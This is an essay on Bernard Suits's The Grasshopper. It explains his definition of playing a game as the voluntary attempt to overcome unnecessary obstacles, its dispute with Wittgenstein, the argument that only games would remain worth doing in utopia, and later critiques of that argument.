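# Bernard Suits's The Grasshopper: would game-playing be the only thing worth doing in utopia?

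## What is The Grasshopper, and how does it define playing a game?

*The Grasshopper: Games, Life and Utopia* (1978), by Bernard Suits, is a work of philosophy in the form of a comic dialogue. Suits defines what it is to play a game, which many philosophers since Ludwig Wittgenstein have thought impossible, and argues that people who had everything they needed would have nothing left worth doing except playing games. The definition has had more readers than the argument about utopia. It became a standard reference point in the philosophy of sport, and scholars of video games quote it too.

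Suits (1925–2007) taught philosophy at the University of Waterloo in Canada from 1966 to 1994. His work on games began with two 1967 articles, one on what a game is and one on whether life might be a game people play without knowing it. *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019), a doctoral thesis that draws on Suits's unpublished papers, treats the rest of Suits's career as an attempt to answer both questions. *The Grasshopper* was the only book he published. He also completed a sequel, *Return of the Grasshopper*, which came out after his death.

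In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings and dances all summer, then begs the ants for corn when winter comes. They tell him that those who dance in summer must starve in winter. Suits keeps the plot but reverses the moral. His Grasshopper, like Socrates in Plato's dialogues, would rather die than give up the life he thinks best, and he argues with his disciples, Skepticus and Prudence, while he starves. In *Homo Ludens*, an early review of the book, Kontos (1981) notes that the Grasshopper's only regret is having asked the ants for food. The Grasshopper admits that winters are real, but he thinks technology may one day abolish them, and he holds that the only point of work is the idleness it makes possible.

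Before he dies, the Grasshopper leaves his disciples a riddle. He has a recurring dream in which everyone alive is playing a game but believes they are going about their ordinary business. Each person vanishes on becoming convinced that they are playing a game. In most of the book, Skepticus reconstructs from his notes the conversations he had with the Grasshopper over the summer about what games are. At the end, the Grasshopper comes back to life and explains the dream by discussing utopia.

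The disciples begin by distinguishing work, which is doing things we value for the sake of something else, from play, which is doing things we value for their own sake. Elsewhere, Suits calls these instrumental and autotelic activity. Play in this sense includes much more than games. Aesop's grasshopper drank, sang and danced, and none of those is a game. So when the disciples conclude that the Grasshopper's life ought to consist in playing games, and not just in leisure, they have to say what a game is.

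Suits later distinguished playing from playing games more sharply. In a 1977 paper on the word "play", Yorke reports, he denied that the two are logically related. A baby splashing water is playing, but not playing a game. A professional hockey player who is in a game for the money is working, even though he is playing a game. On this later view, play also requires more than an autotelic activity. Someone plays only when they temporarily divert to such an activity a resource that they mainly keep for instrumental purposes.

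### The definition

In short, Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", though he called this version only approximately accurate. He developed the full definition in an article by proposing definitions and rejecting them, which helps explain why it has the parts it has.

In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) considers three accounts of games and finds a problem with each. The first is that a game is the opposite of efficient work, because players choose inefficient means on purpose. Golf seems to fit, since someone who only wanted the ball in the hole would not hit it with a stick from several hundred yards away. But golfers want to sink the ball with a club, and they do that as efficiently as they can. The second account is that a game's rules are part of its goal, so breaking them makes the goal unreachable. But a man who wants to save a colleague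 from a murderer, and who will not kill to do it, also has a moral rule built into his goal, and he is not playing. The third is that the rules of a game, unlike moral rules, never bind absolutely. Suits answers with a racing driver who runs over a child because leaving the track would disqualify him. The driver treats a rule of the race as absolute, and although this makes him a monster, he is certainly racing.

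Two claims remain after these failures: the rules of a game limit the means that players may use, and players accept this limit solely because it makes the activity possible. The 1967 definition described the permitted means as "more limited in scope" than they would be without the rules. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) named each part of the definition and changed the wording so that the rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. This is an improvement, because a rule against a useless method would limit the players' means without making the goal any harder to reach. Chapter 3 of *The Grasshopper* uses this later version, in which playing a game means trying to bring about a particular state of affairs using only permitted means, under rules that exclude some more efficient means, and accepting those rules just because they make the activity possible.

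There are four elements here, and golf and chess have all of them.

The *prelusory goal* is the state of affairs that the players are trying to reach, described without mentioning the game (the word comes from *ludus*, Latin for game). In golf it is a ball in a hole. In chess it is an arrangement of pieces in which one king is immobilised. Suits calls winning the *lusory goal*. A golfer might reach the prelusory goal without winning, by dropping the ball in by hand. Chess is a harder case, because explaining what "immobilised" means requires the rules of chess. Suits's answer relies on a distinction between a game and its institution. A teacher can set up a checkmate to show a pupil what one looks like. Both need to know the rules of chess, but neither is playing. This answer seems good enough, although it makes the goal independent only of any actual playing of chess, not of chess altogether.

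*Lusory means* are the ways of reaching the prelusory goal that the rules permit. Golfers hit the ball with a club, and chess players make legal moves in turn. The prelusory goal of a boxing match is to knock the opponent down for a count of ten. Suits observes that shooting him in the head would achieve this very effectively, but it would not be a way of winning.

*Constitutive rules* exclude more efficient means of reaching a game's goal. Golfers may not carry the ball down the fairway, and chess players may not slide a knight along a diagonal, even when that would help trap the king. Suits separates these from rules of skill, such as keeping your eye on the ball, which a player can ignore and still be playing, though badly. A player who breaks a constitutive rule has stopped playing the game. Designing a game is largely a matter of deciding how much to exclude. If golfers could use a self-guiding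 ball that guaranteed a hole in one, they would no longer be playing golf. If the rules exclude too much, the goal becomes impossible to reach, as in a race Suits imagines where runners must stay on the track but the finish line is somewhere off it.

The *lusory attitude* explains why players accept rules that forbid more efficient means. In ordinary life people reject an efficient method because of its drawbacks. Cutting off your head would cure a toothache, but it would also kill you. Golfers have no such reason to avoid carrying the ball to the hole by hand. They accept the rule against it because they want to play golf, which they couldn't do without the rule. In *Games and the Good*, his symposium with John Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka gives the example of a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine. Like a golfer, the farmer uses inefficient means, but he would use the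 machine if he could. Suits gives a similar example, in which a man who just wants to get out of a labyrinth will accept a lift from a passing helicopter, while one who is playing at getting out will refuse it.

Yorke records that Hurka also noticed that each element of the definition contains the one before it. The constitutive rules restrict how players may reach the prelusory goal, and the lusory attitude is an attitude towards those rules. Hurka counts three elements, because knowing the rules tells you which means they permit.

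Chapter 4 of *The Grasshopper* describes people at the table who lack one or more of the elements of game-playing. A *trifler* follows the rules without pursuing the goal, like someone at a chessboard who makes only legal moves but chooses them to form a pretty pattern. A *cheat* pursues the goal but ignores the rules. A *spoilsport*, who tips the board over, cares about neither. None of them is playing chess, though the trifler and the cheat both depend on chess as an institution and need other people to think they are playing.

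It follows that a cheat cannot win. Suits says that if you lie about your golf score, you may collect a trophy, but you have not won the game, because you were not playing it. Critics find this too strict and point to deliberate fouls. A hockey player who trips an opponent to prevent a goal, and then serves his penalty, has broken a rule but is obviously still playing hockey. Suits replied that rules with a fixed penalty are extensions of the constitutive rules, so the foul and its penalty are both part of the game. This reply covers fouls that referees see, but it works less well when a footballer handles the ball unnoticed, since Suits seems bound to say that the player stopped playing for a second and then resumed.

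### Hard cases

Skepticus thinks some games have no rules against efficiency at all, and in chapter 6 he tells the story of Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals who cannot bear artificial restrictions. Mitchell retells the story at length in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. The generals cheat at everything, and one chess game escalates from quick-drying glue on the pieces to an all-night brawl. Since neither will obey a rule, they reason that the only game left to them is a fight to the finish, and they agree to start it the next morning.

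The Grasshopper points out that the generals have made a rule by agreeing on a starting time, since each could more easily kill the other that night. If they respect the starting time, they are giving up a more efficient means so that they can have the fight, which fits the definition of a game. If they ignore it, each is simply trying to kill the other by whatever means work, and there is no reason to call that a game. The generals discover this when each sets out early towards the other and both stop, unable to tell whether the other man has come to cancel the fight or to win it.

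Jesper Juul, a scholar of video games, raises a similar but simpler objection. Suits says that runners may not cut across the infield, but Juul objects that a race could let them do so, and its rules would then allow the most efficient route. Mitchell replies that this is just a shorter race with rules of its own, because the runners still may not ride bicycles or set bear traps for one another. Mitchell is right, since the definition requires the rules to exclude some more efficient means, but not any particular one. A counterexample would have to be a race in which runners may do anything, and that would be the same kind of case as Ivan and Abdul's fight.

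Professionals raise a different difficulty, about motive. The definition requires players to accept the rules *just because* this makes the game possible, yet a golfer who cares only for the prize money is clearly playing golf. Hurka shows that the definition includes him, since he accepts the rules in order to play golf, and plays golf in order to earn money. The lusory attitude concerns why he accepts the rules and leaves open why he wants to play. According to Kontos, Suits looked for a middle way between the view that only amateurs really play games and the view that games are essentially instruments. Yorke finds Suits inconsistent about this across his writings, but the distinction between playing and playing a game seems to remove most of the trouble, because it allows the professional to play a game without engaging in play.

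Tasioulas has argued that Suits's definition is too broad. An army that observes the laws of war gives up efficient means, such as terror bombing and torture, and so does a court that insists on due process before it punishes. The definition therefore seems to count both as playing games. Yorke, who reports the objection, thinks Suits may have to accept this, but Yorke concedes more than he needs to. Armies and courts have reasons for their restraint beyond making a certain kind of war or trial possible, and Suits uses a nearly identical case, the decision not to use nuclear weapons, as an example of restraint without the lusory attitude.

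In other places the definition does differ from ordinary English. People do not usually call mountaineering a game, but Suits counts it as one. Edmund Hillary climbed Everest by the best methods he had, but he still excluded some means of reaching the top. He would have refused a helicopter even if one could have taken him there, because his aim was to climb the mountain, and standing on top of it was only the prelusory goal.

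Although everyone calls Ring Around the Rosie a game, Suits says it is not one, because the children follow a script from beginning to end and are not trying to bring anything about by restricted means. Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, quotes the Grasshopper's verdict that it is "no more a game than *Swan Lake* is". Cops and Robbers does qualify, because it has no fixed ending and the children are trying to keep their parts going. Eichberg, in *Do we need a definition of games?*, a hostile review of the third edition, sees this account as prejudiced in favour of modern competitive sport, with children's play ranked as a defective version of it. The complaint has some force, given how many of Suits's examples are races and golf shots, though he also counts Cops and Robbers as a game, and it is not a modern sport.

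### Suits against Wittgenstein

These mismatches matter most for Suits's disagreement with Wittgenstein, whose *Philosophical Investigations* uses games as its main example of things that share a name but not an essence. Wittgenstein tells his readers to look and see whether all games have something in common, rather than assume that they do. Card games lack some features of board games, and ball games lack others. Not all games are amusing, patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Wittgenstein finds overlapping similarities among games, like the resemblances among members of a family.

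Suits accepts the advice but says that Wittgenstein failed to follow it. According to Suits, Wittgenstein had decided beforehand that games are indefinable, so his look at them was "fleeting, and he saw very little". Suits claims only that games can be defined, not that every concept can. Some of his allies attack the idea of family resemblance directly. Yorke cites Maurice Mandelbaum, who observed that telling fortunes with cards looks very much like playing patience, yet nobody calls it a game. Since an activity can resemble a game without being one, something other than resemblance must determine which activities count as games.

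Others doubt that Suits refuted Wittgenstein. *A critique of Suits's (alleged) counterexample to Wittgenstein's position* argues that Wittgenstein objected only to the idea that every definition must state an essence, not to definitions themselves, and that Suits fails to find a feature common to all games. Arjoranta, in *Game Definitions*, thinks scholars can study games well without agreeing on what all games have in common.

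Hurka defends Suits by arguing that a few counterexamples would not seriously damage the definition. In *Games and the Good* he says that the definition need not fit the English word "game" closely if it picks out something unified, close to what people mean by the word, and philosophically interesting. If climbing Everest has the same structure as golf and Ring Around the Rosie does not, we have learned something that the ordinary use of "game" obscures.

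This defends the definition well but weakens the refutation of Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein was talking about the things that we *call* games, so to answer him Suits would have to find a feature that all of those share. He cannot do that by excluding Ring Around the Rosie, one of Wittgenstein's own examples. Eichberg adds that Wittgenstein wrote in German, where *Spiel* covers both play and games. The child with the ball is a clear case of *Spiel* but at best a doubtful case of a game. Suits defined something narrower than the category that Wittgenstein said had no common feature, so both could be right.

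The meaning of the English word "game" hardly matters to Suits's argument about utopia. He needs a distinct kind of activity in which people take on avoidable obstacles for the sake of what those obstacles make possible, and he has described one. What his definition excludes matters more. If a dance is not a game, he will have to show that people in utopia would not find dancing worth doing.

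## Why would only games be left in utopia?

Suits argues by elimination. He describes a society that lacks nothing, asks which human activities would still have a point there, and concludes that only games would. In the preface to the 1978 edition, quoted in Innis's *Philosophy and the play of life*, Suits writes that "Utopian existence is fundamentally concerned with game-playing". By the final chapter he makes the stronger claim that the ideal of existence consists fundamentally, if not wholly, in playing games. The philosopher Douglas McLaughlin named this the utopian thesis.

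Suits's argument begins with work. He thinks a prudent person gives up something good, such as leisure, only to get something better, such as survival, and tries to reduce these sacrifices to zero. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, the Grasshopper compares prudence to preventive medicine, which would have nothing left to do if it succeeded completely. In utopia, work has succeeded in this way, so there is none left to do.

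The final chapter is a conversation, but its argument has roughly these steps:

1. People do instrumental activities only for the sake of what those activities produce.
2. In Utopia, everything that such activities could produce is available without effort, so nobody has a reason to do them.
3. Whatever is worth doing in Utopia must therefore be worth doing for its own sake.
4. Moral action, inquiry, art, love and friendship all depend on something being missing or going wrong, so Utopia leaves little or no room for them.
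5. People who have nothing to strive for despair.
6. Games give people something to strive for, and are worth playing for their own sake.
7. Nothing else left in Utopia does both, so playing games is the only thing worth doing there.
8. Utopia is the ideal of existence, because people there do only what they value for its own sake.
9. The ideal of existence therefore consists fundamentally, if not wholly, in playing games.

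### What Utopia eliminates

In Suits's Utopia, telepathically controlled machines do everything we now call work. Anyone who wants a yacht, a mansion or a trip around the world only has to think of it. Such things are "as easily plucked from the environment as breadfruit is in Tahiti", in a line Yorke quotes. Rich people can still be lonely or jealous, so Suits adds that everyone enjoys perfect mental health and that "all possible interpersonal problems have been solved by appropriate methods".

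Suits first rules out labour and government as activities in Utopia, then moral action. He thinks of good deeds as remedies for evil or wrong, but nobody in Utopia can suffer either, so there is nobody to rescue, feed or console. He treats the pursuit of knowledge in the same way. People inquire to find things out, and the Utopians already know everything there is to know.

Art disappears for a different reason, which Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* quotes. Art is about what people do and feel, including their "hopes and fears, triumphs and tragedies", and a life without difficulties would give artists none of this to work with. Suits allows that love and friendship might survive in "extremely attenuated forms". Friends admire each other for what they do and share each other's successes and failures, so they would have little to admire or share if nobody achieved or failed at anything.

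So far the argument leaves the Utopians with nothing to do. Suits thinks they would find this unbearable. Success, the Grasshopper says, is "something to shoot at, not live with". Suits calls the Utopians' despair the *Alexandrian condition*, after Alexander the Great, who had no more worlds to conquer. He sees a milder version in scientists and philosophers who solve a major problem, feel let down, and cannot wait to start on another.

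Games would still be worth playing in utopia because players do not need the world to lack anything. Golfers create the difficulty they enjoy by refusing to carry the ball. Suits suggests that Alexander could have given back everything he had conquered and started again, as chess players set up the pieces for another game. Games also let people strive at something for its own sake. People work for the sake of something else, and lying on a beach is pleasant for its own sake but involves no striving.

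Once the Utopians play games, much of what Suits eliminated comes back. Players can admire each other's skill and share victories and defeats, so love and friendship become possible again. Competition gives artists emotions to depict, and morality may return as sportsmanship. This makes Utopia more attractive, but it also changes the claim that only games would be left. If games make friendship possible, then Utopia has other good things, which depend on games. Perhaps this is what Suits means when he calls games the "without which not" of Utopia.

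### Building a house by hand

In one of Suits's examples, a Utopian decides to build a house. He could have one by thinking of it, but he prefers to saw the boards and drive the nails himself. All four elements of game-playing seem to be there. His prelusory goal is a standing house, and his lusory means are his hands and tools. The constitutive rule forbids him to call on the machines, and he accepts it because otherwise he would have no building to do. Ploughshares compares his hammering to dribbling down a basketball court.

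Similarly, a Utopian scientist could look up the answer to her question, but she works it out by experiment, much as someone doing a crossword ignores the solution on the back page. Suits says the same about philosophy and about fixing the kitchen sink.

These examples make the utopian thesis look true by definition. Utopians can get anything without effort, so any who make an effort have turned down a more efficient means. If that is enough to make the effort a game, then Suits has only told us what to call the things Utopians would choose to do, without discovering what those things are.

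Voluntary effort in Utopia may not always be a game, because Suits's definition also concerns people's reasons. Suppose a Utopian knits a scarf for a friend because she thinks one made by the machines would show less affection. If she refuses the machines because of what her friend will feel, she seems to lack the lusory attitude, so her knitting is not a game. Suits could treat her like the golfer who plays for money. She would then be playing a game, but for a further result, and Utopia is not supposed to contain any instrumental activity. The scarf is therefore some evidence against the thesis that only games would be left.

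Yorke clears up more of the confusion by distinguishing two kinds of game. A *game by default* is an activity, such as carpentry, that counts as a game in Utopia only because nobody needs to do it. A *game by design* is one that somebody invents to keep the people of Utopia absorbed.

If Suits means games by default, his thesis is nearly true by definition but quite mild. Utopians would go on building houses and doing research because they liked it. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), the blog of the philosopher John Danaher, favours this reading. If Suits means games by design, he is making the substantive claim that people would need new games to make their lives worth living. But his argument by elimination does not support this claim, since it gives no reason to think that carpentry and science would be insufficient.

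Suits apparently wanted to make the more ambitious claim. The Grasshopper urges his disciples to "begin the immense work of devising these wonderful games now", because people may otherwise have nothing to do when Utopia arrives. Yorke points out that this would be odd advice if people could keep busy with old jobs such as fixing the sink. In the sequel, Suits calls the re-enactment of old jobs "occupational methadone", which would wean Utopians off work until they were ready for better games. He therefore needed a further argument that the old jobs would stop satisfying people, which the elimination does not provide.

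### What else might survive

The elimination also looks incomplete, because activities such as dancing are hard to fit into Suits's account. A dancer is not usually trying to achieve something that a machine could achieve more easily, so dancing has no prelusory goal and is not a game even by default. Dancers also don't need anything to be missing from the world. Suits's reason for eliminating art works well for novels and tragedies, but badly for dance or for music without words. His list of luxuries that Utopians can order includes symphonic performances, so presumably they listen to them.

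Suits could reply that listening to a symphony is a pleasure rather than an occupation, since the listener is not striving for anything. This reply is reasonable, but it supports a weaker conclusion, that games would be the only striving left in Utopia rather than the only thing worth doing.

Knowledge raises a similar problem, because people can still think about what they already know. In his 1977 paper on play, Suits gives Aristotle's contemplation of the Unmoved Mover, the divine source of all motion, as an example of an activity that is an end in itself but too serious to be play. Such contemplation doesn't look like a game either, and nothing in Utopia would prevent it. Aristotle thought that people who know spend their time more pleasantly than people who inquire, which is the opposite of the Alexandrian condition.

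To answer Aristotle, Suits has to insist that success never satisfies anyone for long. His evidence is the behaviour of scientists and conquerors in our world, whose restlessness may be a habit learned from scarcity. Yorke also finds it hard to see why people in perfect mental health would despair at having everything they want. He suggests that some might find tranquillity in having nothing to do, and notes that Suits allows for something like nirvana in the sequel.

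Friendship is a bigger problem, because machines that can supply any object still can't supply a particular person's freely given affection. If one Utopian wants to marry another who prefers somebody else, courting, persuading and apologising will all have a point. Suits stipulates that his society has solved such problems. But if the solution is that everyone feels whatever others want them to feel, their affection is hardly worth having. Philosophical Disquisitions allows that needs for friendship and status may remain after machines have met everyone's material needs. That seems right, but then some instrumental activity remains too.

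It's also not obvious that friends need achievements to admire. Two old friends can spend a week on holiday doing nothing important and enjoy it very much.

Shelly Kagan, quoted by Yorke, objects that game playing "is not a rich enough diet to make life in Utopia ...". Suits could answer that games bring back friendship, art and sportsmanship, so a life of playing them is richer than it seems. But this answer works only if Suits gives up the claim that games are the only thing of value in utopia.

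### Is the last activity left the best one?

Even if the elimination worked and only games were left, it would not follow that they were the highest good. An activity might remain because it needs fewer conditions than the others, rather than because it is better. Courage needs danger, so a perfectly safe world would have no place for it, but few people would conclude that a rescue at sea is worth less than a round of golf.

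Suits has a partial answer to this. We value rescues because drowning is bad, and a decent person would prefer that nobody needed rescuing. Imagining a world without danger helps show how much of a rescue's value is instrumental, and the same is true of medicine and most paid work. The answer is less convincing for discovery. A scientist who finds out something nobody knew has done something a Utopian cannot do by rediscovering what is already recorded, and she need not wish that someone had discovered it before her. Utopia removes the conditions for her achievement, but this does not show that the achievement had no value of its own.

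Suits could also say that Utopia is ideal by definition, because people there do only what they value for its own sake. But this gives people who think discovery or courage is valuable in itself no reason to accept that a world without it is ideal. Hurka, as Yorke reports, criticises Suits on this point and defends the weaker thesis that playing games is one intrinsic good among many, which is at most what Suits's argument by elimination supports.

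Suits later seemed to abandon the stronger claim. In *Games and Utopia*, a follow-up to the book, Suits (1984) describes Utopia as "simply a state of affairs that is logically inevitable" and denies that it is ideally desirable. Yorke thinks this denial contradicts the book, where Suits calls Utopia the ideal of existence. Suits argues that Utopia is inevitable because people work so that they will not have to work, and given enough time they will finish. This is a poor argument because, as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, people who have satisfied one need quickly turn something else they want into a new one, so they may never finish.

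### The dream and the collapse of Utopia

The Grasshopper's dream, in which people vanish on learning that they are playing a game, makes sense only if someone can play a game without knowing it. Suits argued in a 1970 paper that this is possible. He imagined a businessman, J. B. Lovegold, who realises that he has been keeping a weaker competitor in business because he enjoys competing with him. Lovegold takes it well when he learns that he has been playing a game for over a year, but Suits thought that such a discovery would cause either delight or chagrin, depending on the player's attitude to games. A delighted player would try to play better, and a chagrined one would probably stop. But for someone whose whole life is the game, stopping means ceasing to exist, which seems to be what happens in the dream.

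The final chapter describes how a whole society might react to the same discovery. Some Utopians decide that their lives are scarcely worth living if they are merely games. They convince themselves, and then others, that houses built by people are more valuable than houses built by computers, and eventually they pass laws against the machines. In time, everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games go back to being pastimes. Mitchell observes that Utopia has then become our own society. The Grasshopper had wondered earlier whether a carpenter on a roof is just hammering nails or making "some move in an ancient game whose rules he has forgotten".

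The collapse is a problem for the utopian thesis, because if people can be happy only while they mistake their games for necessary work, a life of games is not ideal for them. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020), an article on the work of the philosopher Deborah Vossen, describes Suits as leaving a choice between delusion and oblivion. To avoid both, Vossen turns to the experience of being "in the zone", which she thinks could give Utopians meaningful lives. The Grasshopper seems to hope for games so good that their players will not mind knowing they are games. In *Are there really games in Utopia?*, Erspamer and Ridge find a contradiction in Suits's book.

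### What Suits said later, and how others read him

Suits was blunter in the 1984 paper. Without games, he wrote, Utopians would "die—or go mad—from boredom". People who could learn to enjoy the new games would live happily, and the rest would die out. He expected some "ludic luddites" to resist by discarding or withholding labour-saving devices. Mitchell retells the same paper's example of a football team determined to save labour. The players realise they can solve all their problems by slaughtering every team that comes onto the field. After that they can score whenever they like, but they are no longer playing football.

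In *Return of the Grasshopper*, edited by Yorke and Francisco Javier López Frías and published by Routledge in 2023, Suits imagines Utopia as a network of interlocking games that create scarcity in a world that otherwise has none. Yorke, who read the typescript in Suits's archive, describes several of its other themes. Cheats are thieves, because winning is one of the few things Utopians have to earn, and spoilsports are "lusory murderers". Death matters because it interrupts people's projects, and Suits suggests treating life like musical chairs, where nobody knows when the music will stop but a player who has found a seat is safe. He also turns Utopia's collapse into a theory of history in which "Utopia is found only to be thrown away again and again", because industrious people abolish the need for industry, cannot bear the freedom that follows, and go back to work.

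Yorke found an unpublished paper in which Suits distinguishes writers who draw up blueprints for society from writers who use imaginary societies to analyse concepts, and counts himself among the second group. Even so, some of his description of Utopia reads like a literal forecast. He compared it to Cockaygne, the legendary land where cooked geese fly into people's mouths, and said that all Cockaygne lacked was the silicon chip.

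Other readers look for a lesson about the present. Mitchell reports that López Frías has read Utopia both as a critique of modernity and as a regulative ideal, a standard that guides people although they may never reach it. Yorke's version of the ideal is a guide to designing and playing games now. Mitchell thinks Suits is inviting readers to question the values they attach to work and play. He also cites Allan Bäck, who dismisses the utopian part of the book as "postmodern babble". In *Grasshopper Theology*, Carlson and Bolt suggest that a life of games might fit the Christian hope for the end of time if players cared less about results and more about striving. Antunes, in *Utopia, "Game-Playing," and Formalism*, traces both the definition and Utopia to Suits's formalism.

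The critical reading explains the collapse well. The Utopians who ban the machines feel, like many of Suits's readers, that a life of games would be empty however pleasant it was. But Suits would not have needed to go through morality, knowledge, art and friendship one at a time if he only wanted to mock that attitude. He describes himself as using imaginary societies to analyse concepts, which fits both parts of the chapter. He asks what people would still value if all their needs were met, and the collapse suggests that many of them would miss being needed.

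## Could there be games in Suits's utopia, and would they be enough?

Suits thinks people in Utopia would go mad without games. According to Erspamer and Ridge, his own definitions imply that they couldn't play any.

In chapter 5, Skepticus offers a counterexample to the definition of a game. A man called Smith wants to get home, and he accepts a rule against taking the shorter route just so that he can take the longer one. He seems to meet the definition, but few people would say that he is playing a game.

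The Grasshopper answers that Smith's route may not be inefficient. He defines efficiency as reaching a goal with the least expenditure of a *limited* resource. Using more of something unlimited wastes nothing, so the long way is inefficient only if it uses up something Smith has a limited amount of. The obvious candidate is time, which Suits says is a resource only for someone who treats it as one, and a limited resource only if it restricts which goals that person can pursue. If Smith has nothing else to do, he isn't wasting anything. If he has another goal that also takes time and goes the long way anyway, Suits agrees that he is playing a game, which Suits calls a race with the sun.

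This deals with Smith, but it has an awkward consequence for Utopia:

1. People play a game only if they adopt a rule that imposes inefficiency.
2. Inefficiency requires a scarce resource, so where nothing is scarce, nothing is inefficient.
3. Nothing is scarce in Utopia.
4. Therefore nobody in Utopia can play a game.

The first premise comes from the definition of game-playing and the second from the answer to Smith. The third comes from the last chapter, where Suits contrasts our economic, moral, scientific and erotic scarcities with a culture that "will be based on plenitude". He can't easily relax this third premise, because he relies on the absence of scarcity to rule out art, love and friendship in utopia.

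Suits has a possible reply in *Return of the Grasshopper*, where he calls games "scarcity generators". He imagines a machine that produces scarcity without reducing the supply of anything, and says games are such machines. For example, a card game allows only fifty-two cards, even though the world has no shortage of them.

Erspamer and Ridge answer that a rule is inefficient only relative to some goal, and that neither of a game's two goals involves both scarcity and inefficiency. The prelusory goal of golf is a ball in a hole, and a Utopian could put one there instantly by thinking of it. Nothing needed to get balls into holes is scarce, so a golfer who uses a club doesn't waste anything scarce. The lusory goal is winning, and the rules do create scarcity relative to that goal. A poker player may own a drawer full of aces but can use only the ones in his hand. But the rules of poker don't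 exclude a more efficient way of winning at poker, because Suits holds that nobody can win except by following the rules.

This seems correct as a reading of what Suits wrote, but it is a weaker objection to the idea of games in Utopia. In the ordinary sense of "efficient", getting a ball into a hole with a club is less efficient than doing it by thought, even if nothing is scarce. The contradiction comes from the special sense that Suits introduced to deal with Smith, and he could give up that sense if he had another way to explain why Smith isn't playing.

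### Difficulty instead of inefficiency

Erspamer and Ridge draw on a 2019 essay by Thomas Hurka, who proposed changing the lusory attitude so that game players accept the rules because they want to engage in an activity they value for its own sake, and they value it because the rules make it difficult. If Smith takes the long way for a change of scenery, then, he isn't playing a game. Scarcity no longer matters on this version, because a hole-in-one from a long way off is difficult even where a machine could deliver the ball.

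*Squid Games and the Lusory Attitude*, by Reiland, describes Hurka's other reasons for the change. Hurka once asked Suits whether writing a university exam is a game, and Suits said it is. Exams fit Suits's definition because students try to give correct answers under rules that forbid looking them up, but exams hardly seem to belong with golf and chess. In *The Merchant of Venice*, Portia's suitors must choose a casket without looking inside, and they don't seem to be playing a game either. Hurka's version excludes both cases, as long as the students and suitors don't want the challenge for its own sake.

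The new version has trouble with some cases that Suits handled easily. Professionals who play only for money don't value the difficulty, so Hurka counts them as players only because enough other people accept the same rules for the challenge. Roulette needs no skill, so he has to call it difficult in the sense that players are unlikely to win. Some children's games aren't difficult in that sense or the usual one.

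The change also creates a problem for the utopian thesis, because it allows Utopians to do worthwhile things other than play games. A Utopian who builds a house by hand because carpentry is hard is still playing a game, but one who does it because he likes the smell of sawdust is not, just as Smith is not. Smith's case is a problem for the thesis even without the change. By Suits's own ruling, a Utopian who takes the long way home to look at the trees isn't playing a game, yet the walk seems well worth taking.

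Utopia might also lack the difficulty that games need. Yorke points out that people who knew everything knowable would find chess as trivial as noughts and crosses, and that telepaths couldn't bluff one another. Suits answered that telepathic players could refrain from reading minds, as golfers refrain from carrying the ball to the hole. Yorke imagines Utopians going further and asking their machines for handicaps, such as a limp to make football more interesting. He worries that this would be a kind of self-harm, which Suits rules out. But strong chess players already handicap themselves by giving weaker opponents a rook, and we don't consider that self-harm.

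### Playing because you have to

A second paradox concerns why Utopians play. Suits defines game-playing as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, but he also says that Utopians need games to stay alive and sane. According to Research Outreach's account of Deborah Vossen's work, bored Utopians have "no choice but to turn to games", and the machinery that meets all their other needs also meets this one, by supplying a game. Their playing then doesn't seem voluntary, and the obstacles don't seem unnecessary. Vossen concludes that if game-playing is what makes Utopia intelligible, Suits's definition must be too narrow.

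Yorke sees the same tension. The psychiatrist Eric Berne described people who play psychological "games" because they need to, and Suits objected that such people would have no reason to play if they were healthy. But Utopians who play to avoid going mad seem to be in the same position as Berne's patients. Yorke adds that relieving boredom is an instrumental purpose, and Utopia is supposed to have eliminated those.

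The definition can probably survive this. Reiland argues that people can play a game against their will. His example is the television series *Squid Game*, in which people in debt have to play children's games and guards shoot the losers. The contestants are obviously playing Red Light/Green Light, though they would much rather not be. Reiland therefore drops the requirement that the players themselves accept the rules, and requires only that somebody put the rules in force because they make the game possible. The obstacles are also still unnecessary in the sense that matters to the definition, because even if a Utopian needs a game, he doesn't need a club to get a ball into a hole.

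The paradox is more serious for Utopia than for the definition. Someone who plays only to keep from going mad is like the golfer who plays only for money. He is playing a game, but people in Utopia are supposed to play games for their own sake. Suits could reply that people often have both kinds of motive. A bored child starts a jigsaw because she has nothing else to do, and half an hour later she ignores a call to dinner because she wants to find the last piece of sky. Games probably relieve boredom only when people come to care about them in this way.

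Utopians might also have an easier cure for boredom, the anti-boredom pill that Yorke mentions. Machines that grant every wish could presumably supply it. Nobody would then have to play, and the paradox would disappear, but the claim that Utopians need games to stay sane would no longer be true.

Yorke doubts that boredom would drive Utopians to suicide in any case. He borrows a classification from Martin Doehlemann, who distinguishes the boredom of being stuck on a train, of having had too much of something, and of finding the whole world empty from the boredom that pushes people to try something new. People can feel any of these without contemplating suicide. Yorke adds a fifth kind, "positive boredom", which is the tranquillity he imagines for some Utopians. He offers it as an alternative to both games and death, and suspects that a constant supply of new challenges would interfere with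 it. Even so, he thinks Suits can argue that games are better than tranquillity, because games give people projects to carry out.

Retirement is probably the closest thing to evidence of how people would fare in Utopia. As Yorke says, it is good for some people and bad for others, and those with projects of their own do better. If Utopia is like a retirement that everyone enters at once, some people would despair without games, but many would not.

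### Games nobody has thought of yet

Suits could give up the threat of madness and still claim that games would make life in Utopia worth living, but he would then need to say which games. Rust (2024), in *The intelligibility and adequacy of late-stage utopian games*, presents Yorke's objection as a dilemma. If Utopian games are much like ours, they won't make endless leisure tolerable. If they are very different, we can't know what they are, so we have no reason to want a life spent playing them.

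Suits seems to prefer the second option. He expected "sports and games unthought of today", and he thought Utopians would view the inventor of Rubik's cube much as physicists view people who believed everything was made of air, earth, fire and water. But he never described any of these games.

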